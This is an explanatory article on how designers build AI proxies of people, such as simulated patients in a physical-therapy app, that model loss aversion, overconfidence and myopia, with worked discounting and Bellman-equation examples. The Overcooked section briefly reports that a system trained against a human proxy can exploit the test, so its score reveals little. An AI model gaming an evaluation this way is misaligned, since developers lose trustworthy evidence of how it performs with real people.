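# Modelling human cognitive biases in AI agents that stand in for people, and what goes wrong when the model is wrong

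## What a human proxy is and what it is used for

A human proxy is a model or artificial agent whose choices a designer uses in place of a person's. For example, suppose a patient with an injured shoulder has daily exercises that are unpleasant and take weeks to help. A physical therapy app can send encouraging messages, but to choose a useful one it must estimate whether the patient will exercise today without a message, and what would change that. Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, get that estimate from an artificial patient, a small decision-making program with settings for how much the patient dislikes a session, how much they value a working shoulder, how likely a session seems to help, and how heavily they discount the future. The app is designed to use the artificial patient to work out which messages to send to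 the real one. Shin and colleagues present the scheme as a precursor to studies with users, so its results so far concern only simulated patients.

Designers use an artificial patient because the real one supplies so little data. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same Harvard group, puts the number of interactions in such programmes at tens to hundreds, whereas comparable learning algorithms in robotics need thousands. A proxy makes up for the missing data with assumptions. The most important is its behavioural model, the assumed rule that turns a person's wants and beliefs into choices.

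### Inferring, predicting, testing

How good a proxy has to be depends on what it is for. Some designers want to know what a person values. A social network records which posts a user opens and uses that record to pick the next ones. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) infer what people want by running a model of choice in reverse. They assume a rule by which wants produce actions, observe the actions, and compute which wants would have made those actions likely. Computer scientists call this reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. Its output is a reward function, which gives a number for how much each outcome is worth to the person. Accurate prediction is not enough for this purpose. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model in which this person simply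 likes smoking will correctly predict that they will smoke tomorrow, but it will be wrong about what they value.

Other designers want to know how people will respond to something new, such as a reminder, a price or a public policy. *Anomalies* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an example from car insurance. New Jersey made a cheap policy with a restricted right to sue the default, and drivers could pay more for the full right. Pennsylvania made the expensive policy the default, and drivers could opt for the cheaper one. When researchers presented the two schemes to separate groups, 23 percent of those offered New Jersey's version bought the full right to sue, while 53 percent of those offered Pennsylvania's kept it. A proxy that compared only prices and coverage would have predicted that the same share of each group would choose the full right.

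For this purpose, the proxy needs to resemble the person only in ways that affect the decision. Nofshin and colleagues make this precise by counting two models of a person as equivalent when the best plan of interventions for one is also the best for the other, even if the models assign the person different rewards or predict different behaviour.

Proxies also let developers test or train an AI system without recruiting people for every trial. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) did this with a version of Overcooked, a kitchen game in which two players have to cooperate. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout, split the recordings into two sets, and trained a model to imitate the players in each set (behaviour cloning). One imitation served as the human model available during development, and the other, which they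 called the ground-truth human proxy, stood in for people at test time. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) also evaluates AI partners against imitations of this kind, each trained on between three and five recorded trials, which is very little data for representing people in general. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) points out another problem, which is that a system that trains against a human proxy can easily exploit the test, and its score then reveals little about how it would do with real players. A proxy that stands in for the user of an AI system is commonly called a user simulator, and is now usually a language model.

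### Choice as a Markov decision process

Many of these proxies use the same mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. It describes a situation through a set of states (how far the shoulder has recovered), a set of actions (exercise or skip), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It also assigns a reward to each step. A discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. With γ at 0.6, 10 points tomorrow count as 6 today, and 10 points the day after count as 3.6. "Markov" means that the chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action taken, not on how the patient reached that state.

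An agent's policy, which has nothing to do with public policy, is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The best policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and the Bellman equation breaks the search for it into single steps:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

V(s) is the value of being in state s, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching it, and r is the reward for that transition. The sum is over all possible next states. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possibilities, and the value of a state is the value of the best action available in it.

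Shin and colleagues' default settings give an example small enough to work by hand. Each session subtracts 1 point for the patient's discomfort, and recovery adds 10. A session moves the patient one stage forward with probability 0.6, giving up is worth 0, and γ is 0.6. Suppose the patient is two stages from recovery and, to keep the sum short, has only two days left.

The patient's choices can be worked out backwards from the second day. For a patient who is one stage away by then, exercising subtracts 1 and gives a 0.6 chance of 10, so it is worth −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5. Skipping is worth 0, so the patient exercises. A patient who is still two stages away can no longer finish in time and skips, for a value of 0. On the first day, exercising subtracts 1 and leads, with probability 0.6, to a state worth 5 tomorrow, which γ discounts to 3 today. Exercising is therefore worth −1 + 0.6 × 3 = 0.8,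 slightly more than the 0 for skipping, so the patient exercises. Shin and colleagues' model has no deadline, so the patient can repeat a failed session, which raises the value to about 1.8 but doesn't change the choice.

### The noisy-rational model

A patient who followed this rule exactly would make the same choice every time the same situation arose, but people are less consistent. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure sums of money in sessions several days apart. Six gambles were repeated, and the cash values implied by the students' choices on successive occasions had an average correlation of only 0.55.

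The standard way to allow for this is the noisy-rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability:

π(a | s) ∝ exp( β × Q(s, a) )

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of that action from the Bellman calculation, and ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. The constant β (beta) sets how closely choice follows value. Every action is equally likely at β = 0, and the probability of the best action approaches 1 as β grows without limit. For the patient above, exercising on the first day is worth 0.8 and the other action is worth 0, so the chance of exercising is 50 percent at β = 0, 69 percent at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 5.

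Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe this as the most popular random-choice model in reward inference. They also put the noise in the Bellman equation, so the value a person places on tomorrow accounts for the mistakes they may make then. The percentages above include noise only in the first day's choice. Doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so a careless person with strong preferences can behave just like a careful person with weak ones.

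### Loss aversion, overconfidence and myopia

In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) define cognitive biases as systematic deviations from rational judgment. They had built models of user behaviour from click logs at the software company Adobe, one with 1.75 billion clicks, but still concluded that the next generation of recommendation systems would have to take biases into account.

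Loss aversion means weighting a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, measured from a reference point that is often what the person already has. Kahneman and colleagues gave a coffee mug to every other student in a class at Cornell University and opened a market for the mugs. Because the 22 mugs were assigned by chance, about 11 should have changed hands. The students made only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades in four rounds. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer would pay at most $2.25 to $2.75. The same students had just traded tokens with a fixed cash value almost exactly as predicted, which rules out confusion about how the market worked.

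A second experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, showed that the gap came from the owners. Sellers, who had a mug, wanted $7.12 for it. Choosers, who had no mug and could take either a mug or cash, accepted $3.12, even though both groups were choosing between the same mug and the same sums of money.

The pattern holds for bets too. Tversky and Kahneman's students would accept an even chance of losing $25 only if they could win about $61, and their median loss-aversion coefficient, the factor by which a loss outweighs an equal gain, was 2.25. Later studies support the finding. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, found a mean of 1.955 across 607 published estimates. Ruggeri (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original questions behind prospect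 theory, the account of risky choice that includes loss aversion. The results held for 94 percent of the items, with some weakening.

Overconfidence means overestimating one's chance of success or one's control over events. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81 percent put their own chance of success at 70 percent or better, and a third were certain they would succeed, but only 39 percent rated other people's businesses that highly. This gap between how owners rate themselves and how they rate others is stronger evidence of overconfidence than the failure of many new firms, since a small chance of a fortune can be a reasonable gamble.

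The classic source on perceived control over events is Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975). People who had picked their own lottery ticket were twice as likely to refuse to sell it as people given one at random, although every ticket had the same odds. This evidence is shakier. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), cites four replication experiments from 1995 and concludes that the effect is less robust than Langer's paper implied.

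Myopia means giving delayed outcomes less weight than the person's own long-run aims justify. Impatience alone is not myopia, because someone may prefer to have things sooner and never regret it. A reversal of preference is better evidence, as in an example from Evans and colleagues. A person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the same person takes the $100.

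A constant discount factor cannot produce this reversal, because delaying both payments by 30 days shrinks them in the same proportion and keeps their order. Hyperbolic discounting produces it because the proportions change. If a delay of d days divides a sum by 1 + d, the comparison is 100 against 55 today and 3.23 against 3.44 after the 30-day delay. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats hyperbolic discounting as the empirical pattern in people, and *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) notes that an agent maximising ordinary discounted reward would never reverse itself in this way. Many proxies still use a low constant discount factor, γ, because it is simpler. For example, Shin and colleagues' myopic patient has a γ of 0.1.

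### Why noise cannot stand in for bias

In the patient's calculation, myopia lowers γ, loss aversion gives more weight to the discomfort of a session, and overconfidence raises the patient's estimate of the chance that a session helps. The table repeats the two-day example, changing one setting at a time. The value of γ that fits the patient's own long-run aims is assumed to be 0.6.

| Patient | Value of exercising on the first day | Chance of exercising, β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
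|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.80 | 50% | 69% | 98% |
| Myopic (γ = 0.1) | −0.70 | 50% | 33% | 3% |
| Loss-averse (discomfort counts double) | −0.56 | 50% | 36% | 6% |
| Overconfident (believed chance 0.9, true chance 0.6) | 3.32 | 50% | 97% | over 99% |

The unbiased patient misses some sessions at any finite β, but the probability of exercising never falls below 50 percent, because the formula never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one. As the noise decreases, this patient's choices settle on the best action, while the myopic patient attends fewer sessions. No value of β turns the first row into the second. More data will not help, because averaging over many observations cancels random errors but not a shift in one direction.

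Overconfidence happens to do no harm in the table because it pushes the patient towards an action that was worth taking anyway. If recovery were worth 6 points instead of 10, exercising would have a value of −0.06 at the true odds and would no longer be worthwhile. The overconfident patient would estimate its value at 1.38 and keep exercising.

A designer can still fit the noisy-rational model to the myopic patient, but the estimates will be wrong. The patient skips most sessions, and if γ stays at 0.6, the model can fit this only by making recovery worth less to the patient, or the exercises more unpleasant, than they really are. This difference between the assumed behavioural model and how the person actually chooses is called misspecification. It also occurs when the designer assumes the wrong bias. A myopic patient and an underconfident one, who doubts that the exercises work, may skip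 the same sessions. In Shin and colleagues' simulations, once recovery is near, the myopic patient needs a message that makes later consequences feel closer, such as a reminder that skipping today means a stiff shoulder later, while the underconfident patient needs graphs of progress so far. An app that modelled the myopic patient as underconfident would send the graphs to someone who already believed that the exercises work.

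## Writing loss aversion, overconfidence and myopia into an agent

A designer can model each bias by changing a different part of the Bellman equation. Chan and colleagues change one term at a time. Loss aversion changes the reward r, overconfidence changes the transition probabilities P, and myopia changes the discount factor γ or the way the equation uses it. The designer then solves the altered equation, and the agent acts on the resulting values. These changes affect only the agent's planning. An overconfident patient expects exercise sessions to work more often than they do, but the shoulder still recovers at its real rate.

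### Loss aversion changes the reward

Chan and colleagues model loss aversion with a function f that turns each reward r into the value the person feels:

f(r) = log(1 + r) if r is above 0

f(r) = 0 if r is 0

f(r) = −c × log(1 + |r|) if r is below 0

The constant c sets how much more heavily losses weigh than gains. With c = 2, losing 5 points hurts twice as much as gaining 5 points pleases. The logarithm also makes each extra point matter less than the one before, so a gain of 10 feels only about 3.5 times as large as a gain of 1. Setting c to 1 therefore removes the loss aversion but still leaves the modelled person biased. The patient from the previous section was two stages from recovery and barely willing to exercise. Under this formula, that patient gives up even at c = 1, because the logarithm shrinks the value of recovery far more than it shrinks the discomfort.

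*Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (Liu He, 2026) uses a simpler rule for a program that learns to trade. The program's reward is the change in its portfolio's value since the last step, and a multiplier λ (lambda) enlarges that change when it is negative. At λ = 1 the agent has no loss aversion or other distortion.

Both rules need a reference point. Chan and colleagues set it at zero reward in each step, and the trading program uses the portfolio's value one step earlier. Suppose an investor buys a share at $100, and its price rises to $120 and then falls to $115. The trading program records a $5 loss, which it counts as $10 at λ = 2. An investor who measures from the purchase price is still $15 ahead and feels no loss.

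To model this investor, the designer has to add the purchase price to the state, because an agent in a Markov decision process can react only to what the state contains. Modelling the mug experiments requires a similar addition, because an agent with no record of who owns the mug would value it equally as a seller and as a chooser. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which gives learning agents the preferences of prospect theory, acknowledges that building these biases into them takes a lot of subjective judgment. It leaves for future work a comparison with agents that have no reference point in their state.

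He expected biased agents to trade better than unbiased ones, and tested loss multipliers (λ) of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3. The agents used Q-learning, which adjusts the estimated value of an action after each reward. Agents with multipliers of 1.5 and 2 did not consistently outperform those with 1, and agents with 2.5 or 3 lost money faster. He suggests that multiplying losses is too crude, and that a better model may need reference points or framing effects.

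The experiment is a weak test of that idea. It used 200 simulated daily prices that moved at random, so there was no pattern to learn and no trading rule could be expected to make a profit. Agents that started with shares ended with gains, but this may have been because the simulated price happened to rise. The study also didn't compare any agent with human traders, so it doesn't show whether λ = 2 makes a program behave more like a person, which is what matters for a human proxy.

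### Overconfidence as a false belief

The simplest way to make an agent overconfident is to give it too high a probability of success. Shin and colleagues' overconfident patient believes the chance of progress is 0.9 when it is actually 0.6.

Chan and colleagues use two rules that work out the false belief from the true probabilities. For the illusion of control, they raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

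believed P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

The sum covers every state s″ that could come next. Powers above 1 shrink small probabilities more than large ones, so the agent becomes surer of whatever was already most likely. With n = 2, a 0.6 chance of success becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69, while a 0.3 chance falls to about 0.16. As n grows, the agent treats the most likely outcome as almost certain. A person who follows this rule is too confident that likely plans will work and too pessimistic about unlikely ones.

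Optimism is a separate rule, which tilts the probabilities towards good outcomes:

believed P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) × exp( ω × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ) )

The expression in the inner brackets measures how good the outcome would be, and ω (omega) sets the strength of the tilt. A positive ω raises the agent's estimate of the chance of any good outcome, including an unlikely one, and raises it further when more is at stake. A negative ω makes the agent pessimistic.

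The table applies all three rules to a patient who is one stage from recovery and has one day left. Success brings 9 points (10 for recovery minus 1 for the session), and failure brings −1.

| Rule for the believed chance of success | True chance 0.6 | True chance 0.3 | True chance 0.6, recovery worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Illusion of control, n = 2 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
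| Optimism, ω = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

These patients would respond differently to a treatment that usually fails. The optimist would be keener to try it than an unbiased patient, and the patient with an illusion of control would be less keen. A designer who has seen the patient deal only with likely successes could not tell which rule applies.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* defines overconfidence in nearly the same way as the illusion of control, by making the most likely next state seem more likely to the agent than it is. Its simulated agents cross a grid where any step may slip sideways. The overconfident agent underestimates the risk of slipping, so it takes the shortest path to the reward, right beside a large area of penalties. An underconfident agent takes a long detour to avoid penalties it would probably never have hit.

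### Overconfidence as a way of learning

He's trading program has a rule for overconfidence that involves no belief about probabilities. While it learns, the program sometimes picks an action at random in order to explore, and the rule makes it do this less often after a run of gains:

ε = ε₀ × exp( −b × max(0, average recent reward) )

Here ε (epsilon) is the chance of a random action, ε₀ is its usual level and b sets how strongly recent gains reduce it. If ε₀ is 10 percent and b is 1, an average recent gain of 1 cuts the chance of a random action to 3.7 percent. After a run of losses, the chance returns to 10 percent.

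He describes overconfident traders as people who trade too often and underestimate risk. The rule makes the program explore less, which does not directly produce either habit. The program can buy, sell or hold, so two out of three random actions are trades. If it has learned that holding is best, exploring less will make it trade less. The effect may also disappear with experience. Q-learning estimates what each action would be worth if the agent chose well from then on, even if the agent sometimes acts at random while learning, so with enough data the overconfident program should reach the same estimates as an unbiased one. He reports no experiment that tests the overconfidence rule separately.

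A third possibility is that people become overconfident because they learn more from good news than from bad. Shen and Feng (2024), in *CM-DQN*, study confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Their agent has two learning rates, which set how far it moves its estimate towards each new result. For options it chose, it uses the higher rate when the result is better than expected and the lower rate when the result is worse. For options it passed up, it does the reverse.

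Suppose the rates are 0.3 and 0.1, and an option pays 1 point 60 percent of the time. If the agent keeps choosing that option, its estimate will average 0.82. If it keeps passing up another option that pays 1 point 40 percent of the time, its estimate for that one will average 0.18. Both estimates are wrong, but the gap between them is wider than the true gap, so a noisy chooser is more likely to pick the better option. This probably explains why, in Shen and Feng's simulations with payoff chances of 0.4 and 0.6, agents with this bias tended to earn more than unbiased ones. They found the same in a simulated moon landing, but ran each version only once.

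These mechanisms predict different reactions to failure. Shin and colleagues' patient believes the chance of progress is 0.9 no matter how many sessions fail. In He's model, the program returns to its normal behaviour as soon as its recent results turn bad. Shen and Feng's agent lowers its estimate, but slowly. A proxy therefore can't predict what a person will do after a setback from the label "overconfident" alone.

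### Three forms of myopia

Chan and colleagues make an agent myopic by giving it a low discount factor, having it plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, or having it discount hyperbolically.

A low γ shrinks distant rewards but never to zero, so a large enough reward will still motivate the agent. For example, a patient with a γ of 0.1 who is three stages from recovery won't exercise for a recovery worth 10 points, but would for one worth more than about 455. A patient who plans only two days ahead won't exercise however large the reward, because recovery takes at least three days and so lies outside the plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* models myopia as a short planning horizon like this, and its myopic agent goes straight to a small reward nearby without considering the largest one on the grid.

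Hyperbolic discounting is harder to fit into the Bellman equation, which uses the same γ at every step. When a delay of d days divides a reward by 1 + d, the first day of waiting multiplies the reward's value by 0.5, the second by 0.67 and the third by 0.75. The right multiplier depends on how far away the state is, which the ordinary equation doesn't include.

Chan and colleagues get around this with a formula that they adapt from earlier work by Alexander and Brown:

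V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ) / ( 1 + k V(s′) )

A larger k means a stronger preference for rewards now. The formula produces a hyperbolic curve for a single reward, but it cannot reproduce the preference reversal that makes hyperbolic discounting interesting. In the earlier choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, with k = 0.01, the $100 is valued at 100 and the $110 at 52. If both payments are delayed by another 30 days, the values are 3.23 and 3.13, so the $100 is still preferred, whereas true hyperbolic discounting would favour the $110. The preference never reverses because each extra day of delay applies the same calculation to both values, and that calculation always keeps the larger one larger.

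Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, describe the same weakness in learning models. They studied precommitment, which means removing an option now because one expects to give in to it later, as when someone puts savings into an account that penalises withdrawals. Of four models meant to produce hyperbolic discounting, three, including Alexander and Brown's, could not precommit. In these three, discounting starts afresh at every step, so the agent never switches from preferring the larger, later reward to preferring the smaller, sooner one as the rewards get closer.

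The fourth model, Kurth-Nelson and Redish's own, runs many exponential discounters in parallel and averages their valuations. This produces hyperbolic discounting because the average of γᵗ over all γ from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t).

Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014), in *Discounting of reward sequences*, replied that a small change would let their model precommit too. Their original formula divides kV by the reward the agent expects from the whole trial, a scaling that Chan and colleagues leave out. Zarr and colleagues report that, in unpublished simulations, the agent precommits if it divides by the reward still to come instead. They also asked 25 people to choose between money now and a series of three later payments of $1,000. A model that discounts each payment separately generally fitted the answers better than their formula did. The averaged version is therefore the safer choice for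 a proxy that has to reproduce changes of mind.

Economists often use a simpler substitute, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds one step to ordinary exponential discounting by multiplying every future reward by an extra factor below 1. With an extra factor of 0.7 and a daily factor of 0.95, $110 tomorrow is worth about $73 today, so the person takes $100 today instead. If the choice is between $100 in a month and $110 a day later, the extra factor applies to both and cancels out, so the person chooses the $110. *It will be worth it, in the end* points out that hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting differ in shape but predict the same reversal.

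### Why only exponential discounters keep to their plans

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment only if the relative weight it gives to any two future dates stays the same as those dates approach. If the relative weight changes, one can always construct a pair of rewards that the agent will rank one way now and the other way later.

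Now suppose that the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is. After thirty days, the thirtieth and thirty-first days from now become today and tomorrow. For their relative weights to stay the same, the ratio of tomorrow's weight to today's must equal the ratio of the thirty-first day's weight to the thirtieth's. The same holds for every pair of neighbouring days, so each day of delay must multiply value by the same number. This is exponential discounting, and the economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other rule of this kind avoids reversals.

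The result also applies to the short planning horizon. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward now or wait while it grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that looks only two steps ahead waits at the first step because 2/3 next time is better than 1/2 now, and waits again at the second because 3/4 is better than 2/3. It always plans to collect the reward next time and never does. An exponential agent with a γ of 0.9 calculates at the start that the third opportunity is best, and takes it. A planner with a fixed end date also keeps to its plans, because the date doesn't move as the agent gets closer to it. So a designer who models a procrastinator with a low γ has chosen the one form of myopia in which the agent never puts off what it planned to do.

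An agent that discounts non-exponentially can reverse its plans, but it doesn't always do so. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) ran hyperbolic agents with different discounting strengths through a simulated choice between instant and delayed rewards. At one strength, the agent procrastinated forever, always planning to go for the better reward later. At every other strength tested, the agent kept to its plan.

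Reversals can also happen when discounting is exponential at every moment but the discount factor changes over time. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives the example of an agent that becomes more myopic one step later and drops its original plan. This could happen in the physical therapy app, because Shin and colleagues assume that a message raises the patient's γ for only one day. A patient who receives a message and decides to exercise until the shoulder recovers may abandon the plan the next morning.

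A person may abandon a plan for reasons other than hyperbolic discounting. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* describes someone who plans to avoid biscuits but changes their mind on seeing the biscuit tin. In the paper's account, seeing the tin brings back the value the person learned from eating biscuits in the past. Planning and habit then lead to different choices, even though both discount the future at the same rate. A proxy with hyperbolic discounting would predict that the person gives in whenever biscuits are close, while a proxy based on habit would predict this only when the tin is in sight.

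Some uses do not need an exact model of how people discount the future. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated apps that had to learn the odds of progress while deciding when to intervene. A well-chosen exponential discount factor worked better than a hyperbolic model, even though the simulated people discounted hyperbolically.

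### Naive and sophisticated planners

A person whose preferences will change may or may not see it coming. Evans and colleagues distinguish a naive planner, who assumes that their future self will share today's preferences, from a sophisticated planner, who predicts correctly what their future self will do. Their model handles hyperbolic discounting by keeping track of the delay d:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + k d) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

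EU is the value of taking action a in state s, d steps in the future, and U is the reward for that action. The two planners differ only in a′, the action they expect to take next. The naive planner works out a′ as if the delay were still d + 1. The sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, which is what the delay will be when it takes that action. Both planners choose their current action with d = 0.

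Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people choosing where to eat. In a simplified version, with k = 1, a vegetarian café is worth 12 points and is five steps away. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, worth 6 points, after three steps. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 12/6 = 2 and the doughnut shop 6/4 = 1.5, so both people prefer the café.

Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth the full 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she eats the doughnuts. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows she would do the same. For her the short route means doughnuts, worth 1.5, while a six-step detour to the café is worth 12/7, or about 1.7, so she takes the detour.

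An observer who assumed a constant discount factor would struggle to explain what either Alice or Beth does. Alice walks past the turning to a closer doughnut shop and then eats doughnuts anyway, and Beth takes a longer walk for no visible reason. Beth's foresight doesn't remove her bias. If the detour were closed, she would walk to the doughnut shop knowing she would eat doughnuts there. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) makes the general point that a sophisticated agent favours its present self as strongly as a naive one does, and differs only in being realistic about what its later selves will do.

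The distinction also matters for tasks that take steady effort. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) models a person who earns a reward for reaching a target before a deadline, such as exercising for a set number of hours in a month. The person discounts quasi-hyperbolically, makes a new plan each day, and finds long sessions disproportionately hard.

In a simple example, a person has two days to do three hours of exercise, with one session a day. The effort of a session, in points, is the square of its length in hours. Reaching the target earns 7 points on the day after the second session, and the person counts all future effort and reward at half their value. On the first day, the best plan is one hour that day, which takes 1 point of effort, and two hours the next, which take 4 points but feel like 2. The reward feels like 3.5, which is more than the total effort of 3, so the person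 starts. On the second day, the two hours take the full 4 points of effort and the reward still feels like 3.5, so the person quits and gets no reward for the first hour.

A sophisticated person with the same preferences would foresee this and do 70 minutes on the first day. The effort of the remaining 110 minutes is then about 3.4, slightly less than the reward's perceived value of 3.5, so the person finishes. Ten extra minutes on the first day determine whether the task gets done, and a proxy that wrongly assumed the person was naive would predict failure.

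Akagi and Kurashima prove that an exponential discounter either never starts a task of this kind or finishes it, whatever the discount factor. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter may drop out partway if their bias towards the present is strong enough, and a lower daily discount factor reduces the bias needed. The bias needed is also lower when effort rises less steeply with the length of a session, because cramming at the end then looks more attractive and people put off more of the work.

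### The physical-therapy model in full

Shin and colleagues' model is simple enough to show exactly how these settings change what a patient does. The stages, the 1 point lost for each session and the 10 points gained for recovery (G) are the same as in the two-day example, but the patient has no deadline. Each time they skip a day, they have a 0.1 chance of quitting the programme for good, which brings a reward D, set to 0 by default. They never slip back to an earlier stage. The designer can also add a chance that an unexpected event, such as an urgent phone call, prevents a session the patient meant to do, but this is off by default.

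The patient plans with a believed chance of progress, p, and advances at the true chance of 0.6. In this model, anyone who is willing to exercise at one stage is also willing at every stage closer to recovery. The patient therefore has only two plans to compare, which are to exercise every day until recovery or not to exercise at all. With D at 0, not exercising is worth 0. If δ (delta) is the number of stages left, the patient exercises when

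G × q^δ / γ > (1 − q^δ) / (1 − γ), where q = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p))

q is the average discount factor over the time the patient takes to complete one stage. If every session worked, a stage would take one day and q would equal γ. Failed sessions make the wait longer and q smaller. The left side of the condition is the discounted value of recovery. It includes a division by γ because recovery arrives on the day of the last session, not the day after. The right side is the discounted number of sessions that the patient expects to need, with each session counting as a loss of 1.

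For the default patient, γ and p are both 0.6, so q is 0.36/0.76, or about 0.474. When the patient is two stages from recovery, the left side is 3.74 and the right side is 1.94, so the patient exercises. At three stages, the left side falls to 1.77 and the right side rises to 2.23, so the patient doesn't exercise. The table gives the same calculation for each type of user, with the left side minus the right side in the last two columns.

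| User | γ | Believed p | q | Farthest distance at which the user exercises | Value of exercising there | Value one stage farther away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.474 | 2 stages | 1.80 | −0.46 |
| Farsighted | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.844 | 4 stages | 0.70 | −0.97 |
| Myopic | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.063 | 1 stage | 5.21 | −0.72 |
| Overconfident | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.574 | 3 stages | 1.13 | −0.41 |
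| Underconfident | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.130 | none | n/a | 0 at 1 stage |

The underconfident user is a borderline case. One stage from recovery, this user sees a 0.1 chance of 10 points for an effort of 1, an expected net gain of exactly 0. They are indifferent, so they don't exercise, because the condition requires exercise to be strictly better than skipping. Any belief above 0.1 would get them to exercise at that stage.

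The overconfident user starts therapy three stages from recovery, where the default user would not. They expect to recover after about 3.3 sessions, but at the true rate it takes 5 on average. The model has no learning, so the extra sessions don't change this user's belief, and they continue until they recover. A real patient might well become discouraged, which the model can't represent. Because it discounts exponentially, it also can't represent a patient who starts with good intentions and then stops for lack of willpower. Dropping out partway is one of the main things the designers of a physical therapy app would want to predict.

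A penalty for quitting affects the users differently. Suppose D is −5, perhaps because the user would lose a long streak of completed sessions. For the default user, not exercising is then worth −1.09 and exercising three stages away is worth −0.46, so they start a stage earlier than before. For the myopic user, not exercising is worth −0.55, because the penalty is probably some days ahead and a γ of 0.1 reduces it to almost nothing. Exercising two stages away is worth −0.72 to them, so they still skip.

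Shin and colleagues don't include a loss-averse user, but one is easy to add by making losses count double. The result depends on what the designer treats as a loss. If the effort of every session counts as a loss, the user exercises only when one stage from recovery, like the myopic user. But Chan and colleagues apply loss aversion to the total reward in each step, as does He. On the day of recovery that total is a gain of 9 points, so that day's effort doesn't count double. Exercising two stages from recovery is then worth 0.24 instead of −0.14, so the user starts there, like the default user.

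Overconfidence can also look like patience in this model. A user with a γ of 0.75 and an accurate belief of 0.6 exercises from three stages away, as the overconfident user does, so an observer can't tell from the starting stage which of them is wrong about the treatment.

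## Estimating a person's biases from what they do

Shin and colleagues chose the settings for the patients in the previous section, but a designer who models a real person has to find out how loss-averse, overconfident or myopic that person is. Designers usually start with values from published experiments and adjust them to fit the person's behaviour. This adjustment is hard because different biases can produce exactly the same choices.

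### Published values as a starting point

The best-supported default for loss aversion is a coefficient close to 2. In their meta-analysis, Brown and colleagues found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. This range is narrow because it describes only the average across the literature, and the values from different papers vary much more. In the 2021 version of the analysis, Brown and colleagues estimate the standard deviation of these values at about 0.74, after allowing for measurement error. Under the skewed distribution they fitted, 95 percent of papers would have a true value between about 0.9, where people weigh gains slightly more heavily than losses, and about 3.8.

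People within a single study differ too. In 85 cases, the original researchers reported both the mean and the median of their participants' coefficients. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, because a few participants with very high coefficients pull a mean upwards. A designer who wants to model a typical participant should therefore use a median. The kind of decision may also matter. Brown and colleagues cite a coefficient of 1.49 from a meta-analysis of consumers' brand choices, and one of 1.31 from a meta-analysis of raw data from gambling experiments.

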